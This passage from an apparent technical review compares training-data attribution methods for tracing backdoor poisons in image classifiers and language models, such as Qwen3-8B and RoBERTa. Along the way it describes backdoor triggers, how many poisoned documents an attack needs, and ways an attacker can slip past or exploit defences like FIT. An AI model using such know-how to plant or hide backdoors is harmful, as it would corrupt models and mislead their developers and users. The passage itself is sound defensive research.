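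| 6 | Correct labels, distorted images | 5% | 93.2 | 41.9 | 84.8 |
| 7 | Correct labels | 5% | 91.1 | 71.7 | 84.0 |
| 8 | Correct labels | 10% | 95.5 | 52.1 | 84.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, which is modest for a loss of at least a tenth of the data.

Deleting the top-ranked images worked better than the detection results would suggest. In setting 3, the AUROC was 74.4%, which means that a poisoned image ranked, on average, below about a quarter of the clean ones, or about 12,600 images. Yet deleting the top 5,000 images cut the attack's success rate from 50% to about 1%, presumably because the attack fails when too few poisoned images remain, even if some are missed.

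Inverse self-paced learning, a rival defence, did about as well as the datamodel search in most settings. It also judges training examples by their effect on the model's behaviour, but it needs no datamodels. It brought the attack's success rate below 1% in settings 1 to 6. In settings 7 and 8 the success rate was still 9.9% and 26.1%, against 3.6% and 3.4% for the datamodel search. Training the 100,000 networks therefore gave a clear advantage only against the attacks that kept correct labels and undistorted images.

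### The kept fraction that hid a backdoor

In setting 2, datamodel weights estimated from random halves of the data barely reflected the backdoor. The training set contained 2,500 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded on 96% of triggered images. Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to check whether the weights reflected the trigger at all. They scored each image by the average weight of the poisoned images on it minus the average weight of the clean images on it. These scores separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 97% in the other seven settings, but only 60.9% in setting 2 (chance is 50%).

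A random half of the data contains about 1,250 of the poisons, give or take 24, and the backdoor was saturated over that range, so the margin on poisoned images did not change. With retraining on random 30% subsets, which contain about 750 poisons, the margin again responded to the number of poisons and the AUROC of the check rose to 99.3%. The blind search, which does not use the labels, then reached the 92.3% in the table.

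This exposes a gap in the argument for the strength assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues justify it with the mean value theorem. A successful attack has a low margin with no poisons and a high margin with all $p$, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. But the method needs the strength to be large specifically at $\alpha p$, which the experimenter sets by choosing what fraction of the data to keep. In setting 2, keeping half the data put $\alpha p$ at a point where the strength was not large.

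Knowing the number of poisoned images would not have been enough to choose the right subset size. Setting 4 also had 2,500 relabelled images but used a different trigger, and there the check scored 97.7% with half the data kept. The poisoned share doesn't help either, because if 5% of the whole set is poisoned, about 5% of a random subset will be too, whatever its size.

More accurate datamodels would not have helped, because the correct weights for the poisoned examples were close to zero on random halves of the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the failure to the strength assumption, not to the quality of the fit. They did not publish a counterfactual score for setting 2, so its value is unknown.

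An auditor would have had a harder time noticing this problem. Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed it by plotting the margin on poisoned images against the number of poisoned examples in each subset. Both axes require knowing which images are poisoned, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Without that knowledge, she would have to repeat the whole procedure at several subset sizes and compare the sets of examples it flags.

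### What datamodels can say at each kept fraction

Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced datamodels, wrote that a datamodel cannot match the true output on every subset, because the number of trained networks is limited and the best datamodel may not be linear. They therefore fitted datamodels with random subsets of four sizes, each keeping a different fraction of the training set.

They also tested different kept fractions in a simulation where they could calculate every answer. The model was a linear regression on 125 data points with 150 yes-or-no features, some present in a tenth of the points and others in up to half. For each feature, they compared the real effect of removing all the points that had it with the effect the datamodel predicted. Large kept fractions worked best for rare features, and small fractions worked best for common ones. Setting 2 fits this pattern, since its large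 group of poisons became visible only with a smaller fraction.

Using margins as the output function solves only part of the problem. Ilyas and colleagues chose them because, for over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, the networks they trained were either all right or all wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues also used margins, but in setting 2 the margin itself stopped changing.

Trying several fractions takes a lot of compute. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks at a kept fraction of 50%, 600,000 at 75%, 750,000 at 20% and 1.5 million at 10%. At each fraction, every image was included in the training data of at least 150,000 networks and left out for at least 150,000. Meeting that minimum takes more networks the further the fraction is from 50%, though networks trained on less data each need less compute. They suggested choosing each new subset based on earlier results, but left this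 to future work, along with a theory of how the kept fraction affects the weights.

### Hundreds of images and hundreds of documents

The smallest attacks in these experiments used 750 images, or 1.5% of the training set. Whether that is a handful depends on if one considers the number or the share. Souly and colleagues poisoned language models with 250 documents, a third as many, but for the largest model those documents were a nearly 10,000 times smaller share of the training data.

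For the attacker, the number is what counts. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With any amount of text, 100 documents failed, while 250 and 500 both raised perplexity by more than 200. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, to switch into German at a trigger, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve they fitted to those runs is

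$$\text{success rate}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

for $\beta$ poisons among $n$ examples. On this curve, an attacker facing a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisons. They caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

These doses give a rough idea of what would happen if models were trained on random halves of a corpus. Half of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents contains about 125 of them, give or take 8. That falls between the dose that failed and the smallest dose that worked, a range Souly and colleagues did not test. If the attack needs around 125 documents, about half the retrained models would have the backdoor, which is ideal for attribution. If it needs 150 or more, hardly any would, and the datamodel would have no backdoor to explain. With 500 poisoned documents, a random half contains about 250, so nearly all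 the retrained models would probably have the backdoor.

The threshold also depends on the training recipe. In the fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate sixteenfold. An auditor who retrains with a shortened recipe to save money could therefore raise the threshold, and the backdoor could fail to appear in models trained on her random subsets for that reason alone.

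The share also matters to the auditor because it determines how much clean material she has to read. In setting 1, the AUROC of 94.3% means the average poisoned image ranks below about 2,800 clean ones. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the same AUROC would mean the average poisoned document ranks below roughly 15 billion tokens of clean text. Deleting the top 10% and retraining would spare her the reading, but it would remove 26 billion tokens and require another full training run.

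The strength assumption may also be harder to satisfy when there are fewer poisons. It compares the trigger with every other feature shared by the same number of images. For groups of about ten, those features include the ones shared by near-duplicate photographs, which strongly affect each other's margins. Near-duplicates are common in CIFAR-10. For about 10% of the test images, most of the human annotators who checked them found a training image from the same scene. Khaddaj and colleagues searched for sets as small as 10 but never planted a group of poisons that small. An attacker targeting one particular image would not need hundreds of poisons. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that, for half of CIFAR-10's test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images is enough to change the prediction.

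### Can sparse recovery reduce the number of interventions?

Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model 100,000 times is impractical, but compressive sensing, a technique from signal processing, suggests that far fewer measurements may be enough. If only $k$ of $n$ training examples affect a query, and their effects add up, then on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ measurements on subsets are enough to identify them. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to language models. In its largest setting, with 11.4 million training examples and about 50 assumed to matter, the formula gives 617, and the experiment used 1,000 subsets. For 250 poisoned documents in the same corpus, the formula gives about 2,700, up to a constant factor that the theory does not specify.

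Datamodels already exploited sparsity to some extent. Ilyas and colleagues fitted them with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Datamodels fitted to results from 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty predicted better than those fitted to results from 300,000 networks without one.

The guarantee in *STRIDE* has a condition that matters a great deal for backdoors. Suppose each example belongs to $d$ of the $K$ subsets. The proof requires that any $2k$ examples be spread so thinly that, between them, they appear in more than five-sixths of $2kd$ different subsets. There are only $K$ subsets, so

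$$K>\tfrac53\,kd,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad k\cdot\frac dK<0.6.$$

The quantity on the right is the average number of influential examples in a subset, which is less than one. This is fine if the examples' effects add up. But if a backdoor needs more than 100 poisoned examples and the training set contains 250, removing one changes nothing and training on one alone does not install the backdoor, so all the measurements would be close to zero.

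Classical compressive sensing also allows subsets that each contain half the data, and needs a similar number of them. Those subsets would remove enough poisons to matter, but bring back the problem of setting 2. They also worked less well in tests by Dagli and colleagues, where the average LDS for the largest model dropped from 0.167 to 0.138.

Most of the savings in *STRIDE* come from not retraining the model. The method freezes the trained model and, for each subset, learns a small adjustment to the model's outputs, meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. To attribute a query, it applies each adjustment in turn, records how the loss changes, and solves for the example weights. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 500 queries, this took 9.9 hours on one processor.

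The drawback is that the interventions are simulated, and the simulation favours additive effects. One of the three terms in the training objective penalizes adjustments whose effects do not add up across subsets. Removing that term lowered the LDS from 0.167 to 0.092, so the term helps on the usual test, but it also makes the method less likely to represent a threshold, even if the real model has one.

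Dagli and colleagues did not test *STRIDE* on a backdoor, but in their closest experiment they fine-tuned a small model on web text mixed with repeated copies of problems from a mathematics benchmark. The resulting models solved at least 80% of the leaked problems but only about a tenth of the others. The researchers then looked for each leaked problem's training copy among the 100 highest and 100 lowest scores. *STRIDE* found 33% of the copies, while LoGRA, a gradient-based method, found 62%. When they fine-tuned the same base model on four ordinary datasets, *STRIDE* had the higher LDS on all four (0.24 against 0.07 on one of them). *STRIDE* therefore better predicted the effects of random subsets but found only about half as many of the planted examples, although this is not a controlled comparison because the datasets differ.

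## Why do gradient-based methods rank some poisoned examples low?

Retraining a large language model thousands of times for one audit is impractical, so most attribution methods for such models compare gradients. A training example's gradient shows how the loss on that example would respond to small changes in the model's parameters. If a poisoned document and a triggered query have similar gradients, training on the document probably made the triggered behaviour more likely. The comparison can take little compute. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports processing all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs.

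In several experiments with planted poisoned examples, though, gradient-based methods ranked them no higher than chance would. The main reasons are that a well-learned example has a tiny gradient, that the chosen output function may hardly reflect the backdoor, and that a poisoned text can be almost identical to a clean one.

### Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK

In this section, a positive score means that the example supports the behaviour, and the loss on a triggered query measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer. Influence functions give training example $z_i$ the score

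$$\tau_i(q)=\frac1n\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i).$$

The gradient on the right describes how the example pushes the parameters during training. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying the gradient by its inverse estimates how far the parameters would move after training converged again. The gradient on the left converts that movement into a change in the query's loss, which approximates how much that loss would rise if someone deleted the example and retrained. For a large network, $H$ is too big to invert, so practical versions approximate its inverse.

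TracIn's sum of gradient products over the training run estimates how much the steps on an example lowered the query's loss in total:

$$\tau_i(q)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. In the original version, an example gets credit only for steps whose batch contained it. A common variant scores every example at a few saved checkpoints.

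For TRAK, Park and colleagues approximate the trained network as linear in its parameters. Training then becomes a logistic regression, which has a well-known approximation for the effect of deleting one example. A simplified version of it gives

$$\tau_i(q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

The vector $\phi$ is the gradient of the output function (the log-odds of the answer), reduced to fewer dimensions by a random projection. $\Phi$ stacks these vectors for the whole training set, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the label of example $i$. Park and colleagues average over several models trained on random subsets, partly to handle duplicates better. Finally, they set small scores to zero, using the cut-off that gives the highest LDS. If a backdoor comes from many weak poisons, this step could set all their scores to zero while barely lowering the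 LDS.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that gradient-based scores share a structure, at least to first order:

$$\tau_i(q)=-\,b_q^{\top}\,K(q,z_i)\,e_i.$$

The vector $e_i$ describes how the training example pushes the network's raw outputs for that example. $K$ measures how much of this push carries over to the query, and $b_q$ measures how sensitive the output function is to the raw outputs on the query. The sign flips when the output function is a loss. A poisoned example can therefore rank low because $e_i$ is tiny, because $b_q$ barely involves the backdoor, or because $K$ is about as large for many clean examples as for the poisoned one.

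### Examples the model has learned too well

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logit of an example's own label has size $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives that label. Suppose the model gives a poisoned image its label with probability 0.9999 and an ambiguous clean photograph its label with probability 0.6. The gradient sizes are then 0.0001 and 0.4, so the clean photograph's is 4,000 times larger. The photograph can therefore outrank the poisoned image on the triggered query even if it has almost nothing in common with that query.

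Gradient-based methods can rank a poisoned example low because its loss is low, which tends to make its gradient small. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the low-loss penalty. It proves that for models with a single output, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient with respect to that output, under conditions that the logistic and squared losses meet. With several classes, an example with a lower loss can sometimes have a larger gradient. The penalty especially affects poisoned examples because networks tend to learn a simple, consistent trigger quickly and with high confidence.

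Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem on a deliberately, unrealistically easy task. They took 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes, added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labeled "airplane", and trained 30 networks. Networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten digits almost at random. Networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 examples clearly caused that prediction.

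The researchers then picked a new zero as the query and ranked the training set. They measured success by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of poisons among the examples ranked at or above a given poison, averaged over all the poisons. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the poisons' share of the data, here 0.015. None of the four existing methods they tried consistently put the zeros in the top five. Influence functions put photographs of frogs there, although frogs carry the opposite label.

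Their remedy, renormalisation, is to divide every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives a method they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

$$\mathrm{GAS}_i(q)=\sum_t\eta_t\,\frac{\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\|\,\|\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)\|}.$$

Renormalisation raised AUPRC on the zeros by as much as 25 times, depending on the method, and GAS did best. AUPRC reached 0.998 when Hammoudeh and Lowd divided only by the loss's derivative with respect to the network's outputs, which is good evidence that low loss was the main cause of the low rankings.

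They then tested published attacks, each time using a known target as the query. The table gives the AUPRC for four of their set-ups.

| Attack | Poisons | Share of training data | Influence functions | TracIn, own batches | TracIn, all checkpoints | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger added to photographs | 150 | 1.5% | 0.091 | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.915 |
| Photographs altered to attack one image | 50 | 0.2% | 0.096 | 0.192 | 0.495 | 0.906 |
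| Film reviews written to attack one review | 50 | 0.07% | 0.005 | 0.120 | 0.316 | 0.996 |
| Film reviews written to attack one review | 10 | 0.015% | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.575 | 0.999 |

The ten poisoned film reviews are a rare cause, mixed in with 67,349 clean examples. The model was RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model that the researchers fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. The attacker had used gradients to choose the wording of the poisons, which may make them easier to find by comparing gradients. Influence functions did better on a speech-recognition backdoor with up to 30 poisoned recordings per digit, where they reached 0.700, against 0.977 for GAS.

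### Is a low score wrong?

A low score for one poison can be perfectly accurate. Suppose $k$ identical poisons are the only training examples that affect a triggered query, and the model is a logistic regression with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ on its weight $w$. The margin on the query is then also $w$, and training settles where

$$\frac{k}{1+e^{w}}=\lambda w.$$

With 150 poisons and $\lambda=0.01$, the margin is 7.59 and each poison has a push of 0.0005. If an auditor deletes one poison and retrains, the margin falls by 0.006, as the influence function predicts, but if she deletes all 150, it falls to zero. The individual effects add up to 0.89, or 12% of the effect of removing all the poisons together.

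As with a saturated backdoor, the estimate is right for deleting one example but not for deleting the whole group. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, related poisons lower each other's loss, which makes each of them look unimportant. GAS avoids this problem by comparing gradient directions instead of estimating the effect of deletion. In the example above, every poison's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's, so every poison gets the maximum score.

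The drawback is that a GAS score does not predict how much the output will change. The ranking can still be useful for choosing which training examples to remove. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on ordinary photographs with no planted cause by deleting the top-ranked training images and retraining. Deleting the images ranked highest by the renormalised methods raised the error rate on the query at least as much as deleting those ranked highest by the original methods, at every deletion fraction they tried.

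### Scoring the whole training run

The low-loss penalty most affects scores computed from the final model alone, because by then the model has usually learned the poisons thoroughly. A trajectory method such as TracIn also includes early training steps, when the loss on the poisons was still high. In the table above, the checkpoint version of TracIn outperformed influence functions by at least a factor of five in every row.

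The scores also depend on which training steps are used. In the experiment with handwritten zeros, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch, so the original TracIn scored a zero in an early batch much higher than a similar one in a later batch. Scoring all the examples at the same checkpoints removes most of this effect of timing.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran GAS on single checkpoints. In every setting they reported, combining checkpoints from the whole run worked better than using only the first or the last. For a backdoor triggered by four altered pixels, the AUPRC was 0.860 with the final checkpoint and 0.989 with the whole run. For an attack that made a network mistake one bird for a dog, it was 0.773 with the pretrained starting point, 0.678 with the final checkpoint and 0.892 with the whole run. An auditor who has only the finished model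 cannot compute the combined score, so she needs the developer to have saved checkpoints.

TracIn sums an example's immediate effects over checkpoints and does not track how later training changes those effects. It could therefore give a high score to a passage like the one in *Learned, Then Lost*, whose effect was no longer detectable at the end of the run.

Differences in gradient length between a network's layers can also distort the rankings. In one set of image backdoors, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the query's gradient. Poisoned examples could therefore rank low if the backdoor relied mainly on the middle layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd normalise each layer's gradient separately, which helped on some attacks and slightly hurt on others.

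### Finding the attacked inputs

Hammoudeh and Lowd also used GAS to search for attacked inputs when the auditor doesn't already know which query to explain, with a procedure they call FIT. They reasoned that an ordinary input has many weak influences and few strong ones, while an attacked input has an unusual cluster of very strong ones.

For each input under examination, FIT computes the GAS scores $v_i$ of all the training examples and standardises them:

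$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\mathrm{median}(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

$Q$ measures spread using the differences between pairs of scores, and a few extreme values cannot distort it. FIT then ranks the inputs by their $\kappa$-th largest standardised score, where $\kappa$ is a small number such as 10. It doesn't use the largest score because one odd training example could then raise an alarm.

The method identified the targets almost perfectly for the speech backdoor, the image backdoors and the poisoned film reviews. For the attack on single photographs, the true target ranked near the top on average. The researchers then deleted the training examples with extreme scores for a target, retrained the model, and repeated this until it stopped making the error. On the film reviews, this removed 99.6% of the poisons and 0.02% of the clean data. Success on the analysed target is guaranteed because the deletions continue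 until the error is gone, so other triggered inputs provide better evidence. For the speech backdoor, cleaning up after one target cut the attack's success rate on all targets from 100% to 4.7%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd say FIT can fail if there are fewer than $\kappa$ poisons, if poisons make up about 10% of the data and so are no longer outliers, or if the attacker makes poisons that look no more influential than clean examples. They tested the last case by adding a penalty on GAS scores to the attacker's objective. AUPRC fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the attack succeeded less often.

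An attacker can also use the defence to damage the model. If the attacker puts the trigger on inputs that already belong to the chosen class, FIT sometimes flags them as targets even though the model's answer is correct. The clean-up then deletes data until that answer changes. In the worst case, this removed about half of the clean data and lowered accuracy by 21 points. Having a person confirm that the answer is wrong before deleting anything would prevent this.

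FIT can only flag inputs it is given, so it will find no unusual pattern if the inputs the auditor examines don't include a triggered query.

### An output function that misses the backdoor

Even an exact calculation can produce a useless ranking if it measures the wrong quantity. Li and colleagues argue that an influence score has no meaning until the researcher specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example, and the training process that follows the change. Two methods that differ in any of these can disagree even if both are accurate. Li and colleagues use "approximation error" only for the gap between a method's result and the exact answer under the same three choices.

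They demonstrated this with a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, which was simple enough for them to compute the effect of each change directly. Ranking training examples by their effect on the query's loss and by their effect on its logit gave two rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.408, meaning they ordered about 70% of pairs the same way. The rankings from a single gradient step and from full re-optimisation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.043.

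Li and colleagues gave a language model a backdoor that depends on two conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, each with a written explanation followed by the letter of the answer. Every question belonged to either a "Review Set" or a "Practice Set", and some carried a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. The 500 poisoned examples came from the Review Set, had the note and ended in a wrong answer. Another 500 were harmless decoys from the Practice Set, with the note and the correct answer. The remaining 4,000 were clean. The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of triggered questions, and stayed about 94% accurate on clean Review Set questions and on Practice Set questions with the note.

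The researchers tested four attribution methods with four output functions. Gradient similarity compares gradients only in the finished model, and LESS was originally designed to select fine-tuning data. The first four columns of numbers show AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples, where random ranking scored 0.105. The last column shows how often the attack succeeded after the researchers deleted the 500 examples ranked highest on the answer logit and retrained the model.

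| Method | Loss on whole response | Loss on explanation | Answer logit | Answer margin | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 79.5% |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 | 5.3% |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 | 81.1% |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 81.3% |

The loss on the whole response is a poor choice because it averages over every token. A poisoned example keeps the original explanation and changes only the final letter. In a 50-token response, the letter would be one of 50 terms in the average, and the other 49 would mainly reflect how the model learned to write explanations. The answer logit isolates the part the attacker changed.

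That change in the output function nearly solved the problem for TracIn. Its top 500 examples included 84% of the poisons and almost none of the decoys. Removing those 500 examples cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%, about the same as the 5.0% that remained after deleting every poison. As in the image experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues, disabling the backdoor did not require finding all the poisons.

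TRAK, by contrast, went from slightly worse than random to slightly better. Its top 500 examples on the answer logit included about a fifth of the poisons, and deleting those 500 changed nothing. So the wrong output function explains only part of its failure. Another part may be that the poisons' gradients had shrunk by the end of training. That would explain why TracIn scored 0.872 on the answer logit while gradient similarity scored 0.221. Both compare training gradients with the gradient of the same output, but TracIn does so across the run. However, LESS is designed to limit the effect of gradient size, and it did no better than TRAK, so size can't be the full explanation.

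When the researchers used LESS with the loss on the whole response, its top 500 examples contained only 11% of the poisons, about what random selection would find. Yet after they removed those examples and retrained, the average attack success fell to 62%, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. Probably one of the three retrained models failed to learn the backdoor. If a behaviour disappears after a single retraining, that is therefore weak evidence that the deleted examples caused it.

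The query and the target answer mattered even more than the output function. On triggered questions, TracIn's AUPRC on the answer logit dropped from 0.872 to 0.061 when the target was the correct letter instead of the attacker's. On clean questions with the attacker's letter as the target, it was 0.308. No method except representation similarity scored above 0.309 when the question was clean or the target was the correct answer. Representation similarity ignores the target answer, so changing the target didn't affect its score on triggered questions.

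No output function worked best everywhere, so an auditor can't pick one in advance and expect it to suit every method. When Li and colleagues corrupted explanations instead of answers, gradient similarity had an AUPRC of 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with the answer margin. In a search for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, switching from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered that of a version of influence functions from 0.535 to 0.421.

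The backdoor result held on Gemma-2-9B, where using the answer logit raised TracIn from 0.246 to 0.855. It was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, where TracIn rose from 0.115 to 0.464. That model had also learned the backdoor less well, with an attack success rate of 49%.

### Clean and poisoned texts that look alike

Poisoned texts are hard to distinguish from clean ones by their gradients when they are ordinary texts with small alterations. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, an earlier paper from the same group, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 5% of a set of 5,000 everyday instructions and responses. They put the trigger "TY" at the front of the instruction and inserted an insult into the response. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned the backdoor, each responding to the trigger more than 99% of the time.

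Across the three models, seven gradient-based methods had AUPRCs between 0.038 and 0.113, where chance is about 0.05. Most of each poisoned example was normal text, so its gradient largely reflected the same things as a clean example's. Differences in length made the rankings worse, because a gradient averages over the tokens of a response and shorter responses tend to have larger gradients. Methods that use raw dot products can therefore rank a clean example higher merely because it is short. LESS, which compares gradient directions, avoids much of the length problem but still scored only 0.048 to 0.113.

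The same methods did better when the poisons stood out. LESS scored between 0.59 and 0.73 when the poisons were 250 harmful requests and responses instead of altered instructions. In a third experiment, the researchers planted short false statements that replaced silver's chemical symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na, and the influence functions scored between 0.52 and 0.66. The scores may be higher because the wrong symbol makes up a larger part of a one-sentence answer than an insult does of a long one, but the false statements were also nearly all about silver, which would have made them easier to pick out.

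The researchers' own method, RepT, compares the model's internal activity instead of its parameter gradients. At one layer, it takes the hidden state $H$ at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. It then takes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which shows how the model's internal state would have to change to begin that response. Joining the two gives a signature for each example, and the score is the cosine similarity between signatures:

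$$h(z)=\big[\,H(z)_{\text{last}}\,;\ g(z)_{\text{first}}\,\big],\qquad \tau_i(q)=\cos\big(h(z_i),h(q)\big).$$

The researchers choose the layer by finding where the hidden states change most from one layer to the next. If no point stands out, they use the last layer.

On the "TY" backdoor, RepT had an AUPRC that rounded to 1.000 on all three models. RepT took 0.43 hours to find harmful examples for a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, while LESS took 140 hours.

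These results are impressive, but the test was easy for a similarity-based method because every poison and every triggered query began with "TY" and no clean example did. A method that only detected the trigger would have scored perfectly, whether or not the examples it picked had caused the behaviour. In one published sample, the response begins "Based on the provided input" and the insult comes afterwards. The first-token gradient can carry little information about the insult in an example like that, so the method probably relied heavily on the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

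In the later experiment with decoys, plain similarity of hidden states reached an AUPRC of 0.492 on Qwen3-8B, far above TRAK, but it put 21% of the harmless decoys among its top 500 examples, twice the rate of random selection. RepT also uses gradient information, which may help it distinguish poisoned examples from decoys. When Li and colleagues added both training and output signals to hidden-state similarity, its AUPRC for finding corrupted answers rose from 0.100 to 0.984. They did not run RepT on the decoys.

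### Separating bad estimates from bad questions

An auditor who finds no poisoned examples near the top of a ranking needs to know whether to change the estimator or the query. Some of the failures above clearly come from the estimator, and no change of query would fix them. Original TracIn gives similar examples different scores because they were in different batches, and raw dot products depend on response length.

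Other failures occur because the auditor asks the wrong question, and a more accurate estimator would not fix them. She misses the backdoor if she explains the loss on a whole response, on the correct answer to a triggered question, or on the attacker's answer to a clean question. She also asks the wrong question if she estimates the effect of deleting one poisoned example when the poisons work as a group. The low-loss penalty can reflect a problem with either the question or the estimator. A tiny gradient may correctly reflect that one of 150 copies is expendable, or it may wrongly rank a poison below unrelated clean examples.

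The cleanest way to tell them apart is to compare the method's scores with exact values of the quantity it estimates. Li and colleagues could do this for their logistic regression but not for an 8-billion-parameter model. Comparing two methods is less informative, because a disagreement about the same quantity shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. For large models, the remaining option is to try several output functions and then retrain without the top-ranked examples, preferably more than once.

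*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to teach a model a backdoor when used alone, yet teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The paper explains this with a toy model in which the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature is the trigger, and the clean examples resolve the ambiguity. The clean examples are then part of the cause, so an attribution method would be right to rank them highly, but AUPRC would count each one as a false positive.

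The experiments with generative language models also used far more poison than a real attacker might need. Poisons made up 10% of the data in the test with decoys and 5% in the test of the "TY" trigger. On the answer logit, TracIn's top 500 contained 84% of the poisons and about 78 of the 4,000 clean examples, a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. If those two rates held in a dataset of a million examples with 1,000 poisons, the auditor would get about 840 poisons mixed in with some 19,000 clean examples, so only about 4% of the examples she read would be poisoned. The ten poisoned film reviews show that a gradient-based ranking can do much better at a far lower poison rate, but the model in that test only had to choose between two labels.

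## Do methods with higher counterfactual scores find more poisoned examples?

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a high LDS is a poor guide to whether a method will find poisoned examples. In studies that report both LDS and a detection result for the same methods, the two rankings mostly agree when the task is to find flipped labels or examples of the same kind of exercise, and agree less when the task is to find unsafe text. None of these studies planted a backdoor. For poisons, the comparison has to combine results from separate experiments, and there the methods with the better LDS often did worse.

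### Why researchers grade methods by LDS

Park and colleagues proposed LDS because they saw problems with the alternatives. Inspecting the top-ranked examples is subjective, and two images can look alike without one having much influence on how the model treats the other. Comparing scores with exact leave-one-out effects is objective but takes too much computation for large models. Detection tasks, such as finding mislabelled examples, are a useful proxy, but they worried that the results depend too much on each task's details to be compared across problems.

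Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, adopted LDS but wrote that it is uncertain whether better counterfactual prediction will improve performance on tasks like finding mislabelled data. Their method, SOURCE, uses a few saved checkpoints to estimate how an example's effect carries through the rest of training. It beat earlier methods on both LDS and a removal test with ordinary test examples. This is some evidence that LDS tracks the ability to find decisive examples for ordinary queries, but it doesn't address detection.

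Later work supports the complaint about detection tasks. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) found no clear correlation between how well detectors find labels flipped uniformly at random and how well they find more realistic labelling errors. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, tested the same methods on finding unsafe training examples and on finding the training text behind a stated fact. From its published figures, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is 0.26 for six methods on Pythia-1B, 0.77 for the same six on Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.40 for four methods on Llama-3.1-8B. An evaluator who relied on only one of these detection tasks could easily pick the wrong method for the other, but these results don't show that LDS is a better predictor of performance on either.

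### Flipped labels

Deng and colleagues used their dattri library to test nine methods on LDS and on detecting flipped labels. They rated each result as similar to random, better than random or much better than random. The table gives the ratings for neural networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR photographs. It leaves out exact influence functions, which ran out of memory on these networks.

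| Methods | LDS | Finding flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Much better than random | Much better than random |
| TracIn, Grad-Dot, two approximations of influence functions | Better than random | Better than random |
| Grad-Cos | Better than random | Similar to random |
| Representer point selection, a third approximation of influence functions | Similar to random | Better than random |

These eight methods form 28 pairs, but only nine pairs differ on both ratings. In seven of the nine, TRAK is rated higher on both. In the other two, Grad-Cos has the better LDS rating but the worse detection rating. So apart from TRAK's lead, the ratings give no evidence that the two measures agree. The comparison is also inexact because the CIFAR test of LDS used only cats and dogs, while the detection test used all ten classes.

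To find flipped labels, Deng and colleagues rank each training example by its influence on itself, which tends to be high when the network had to memorise the example. Grad-Cos scores a pair of examples by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The angle between a gradient and itself is zero, so every example scores 1 and Grad-Cos can do no better than chance, whatever its LDS.

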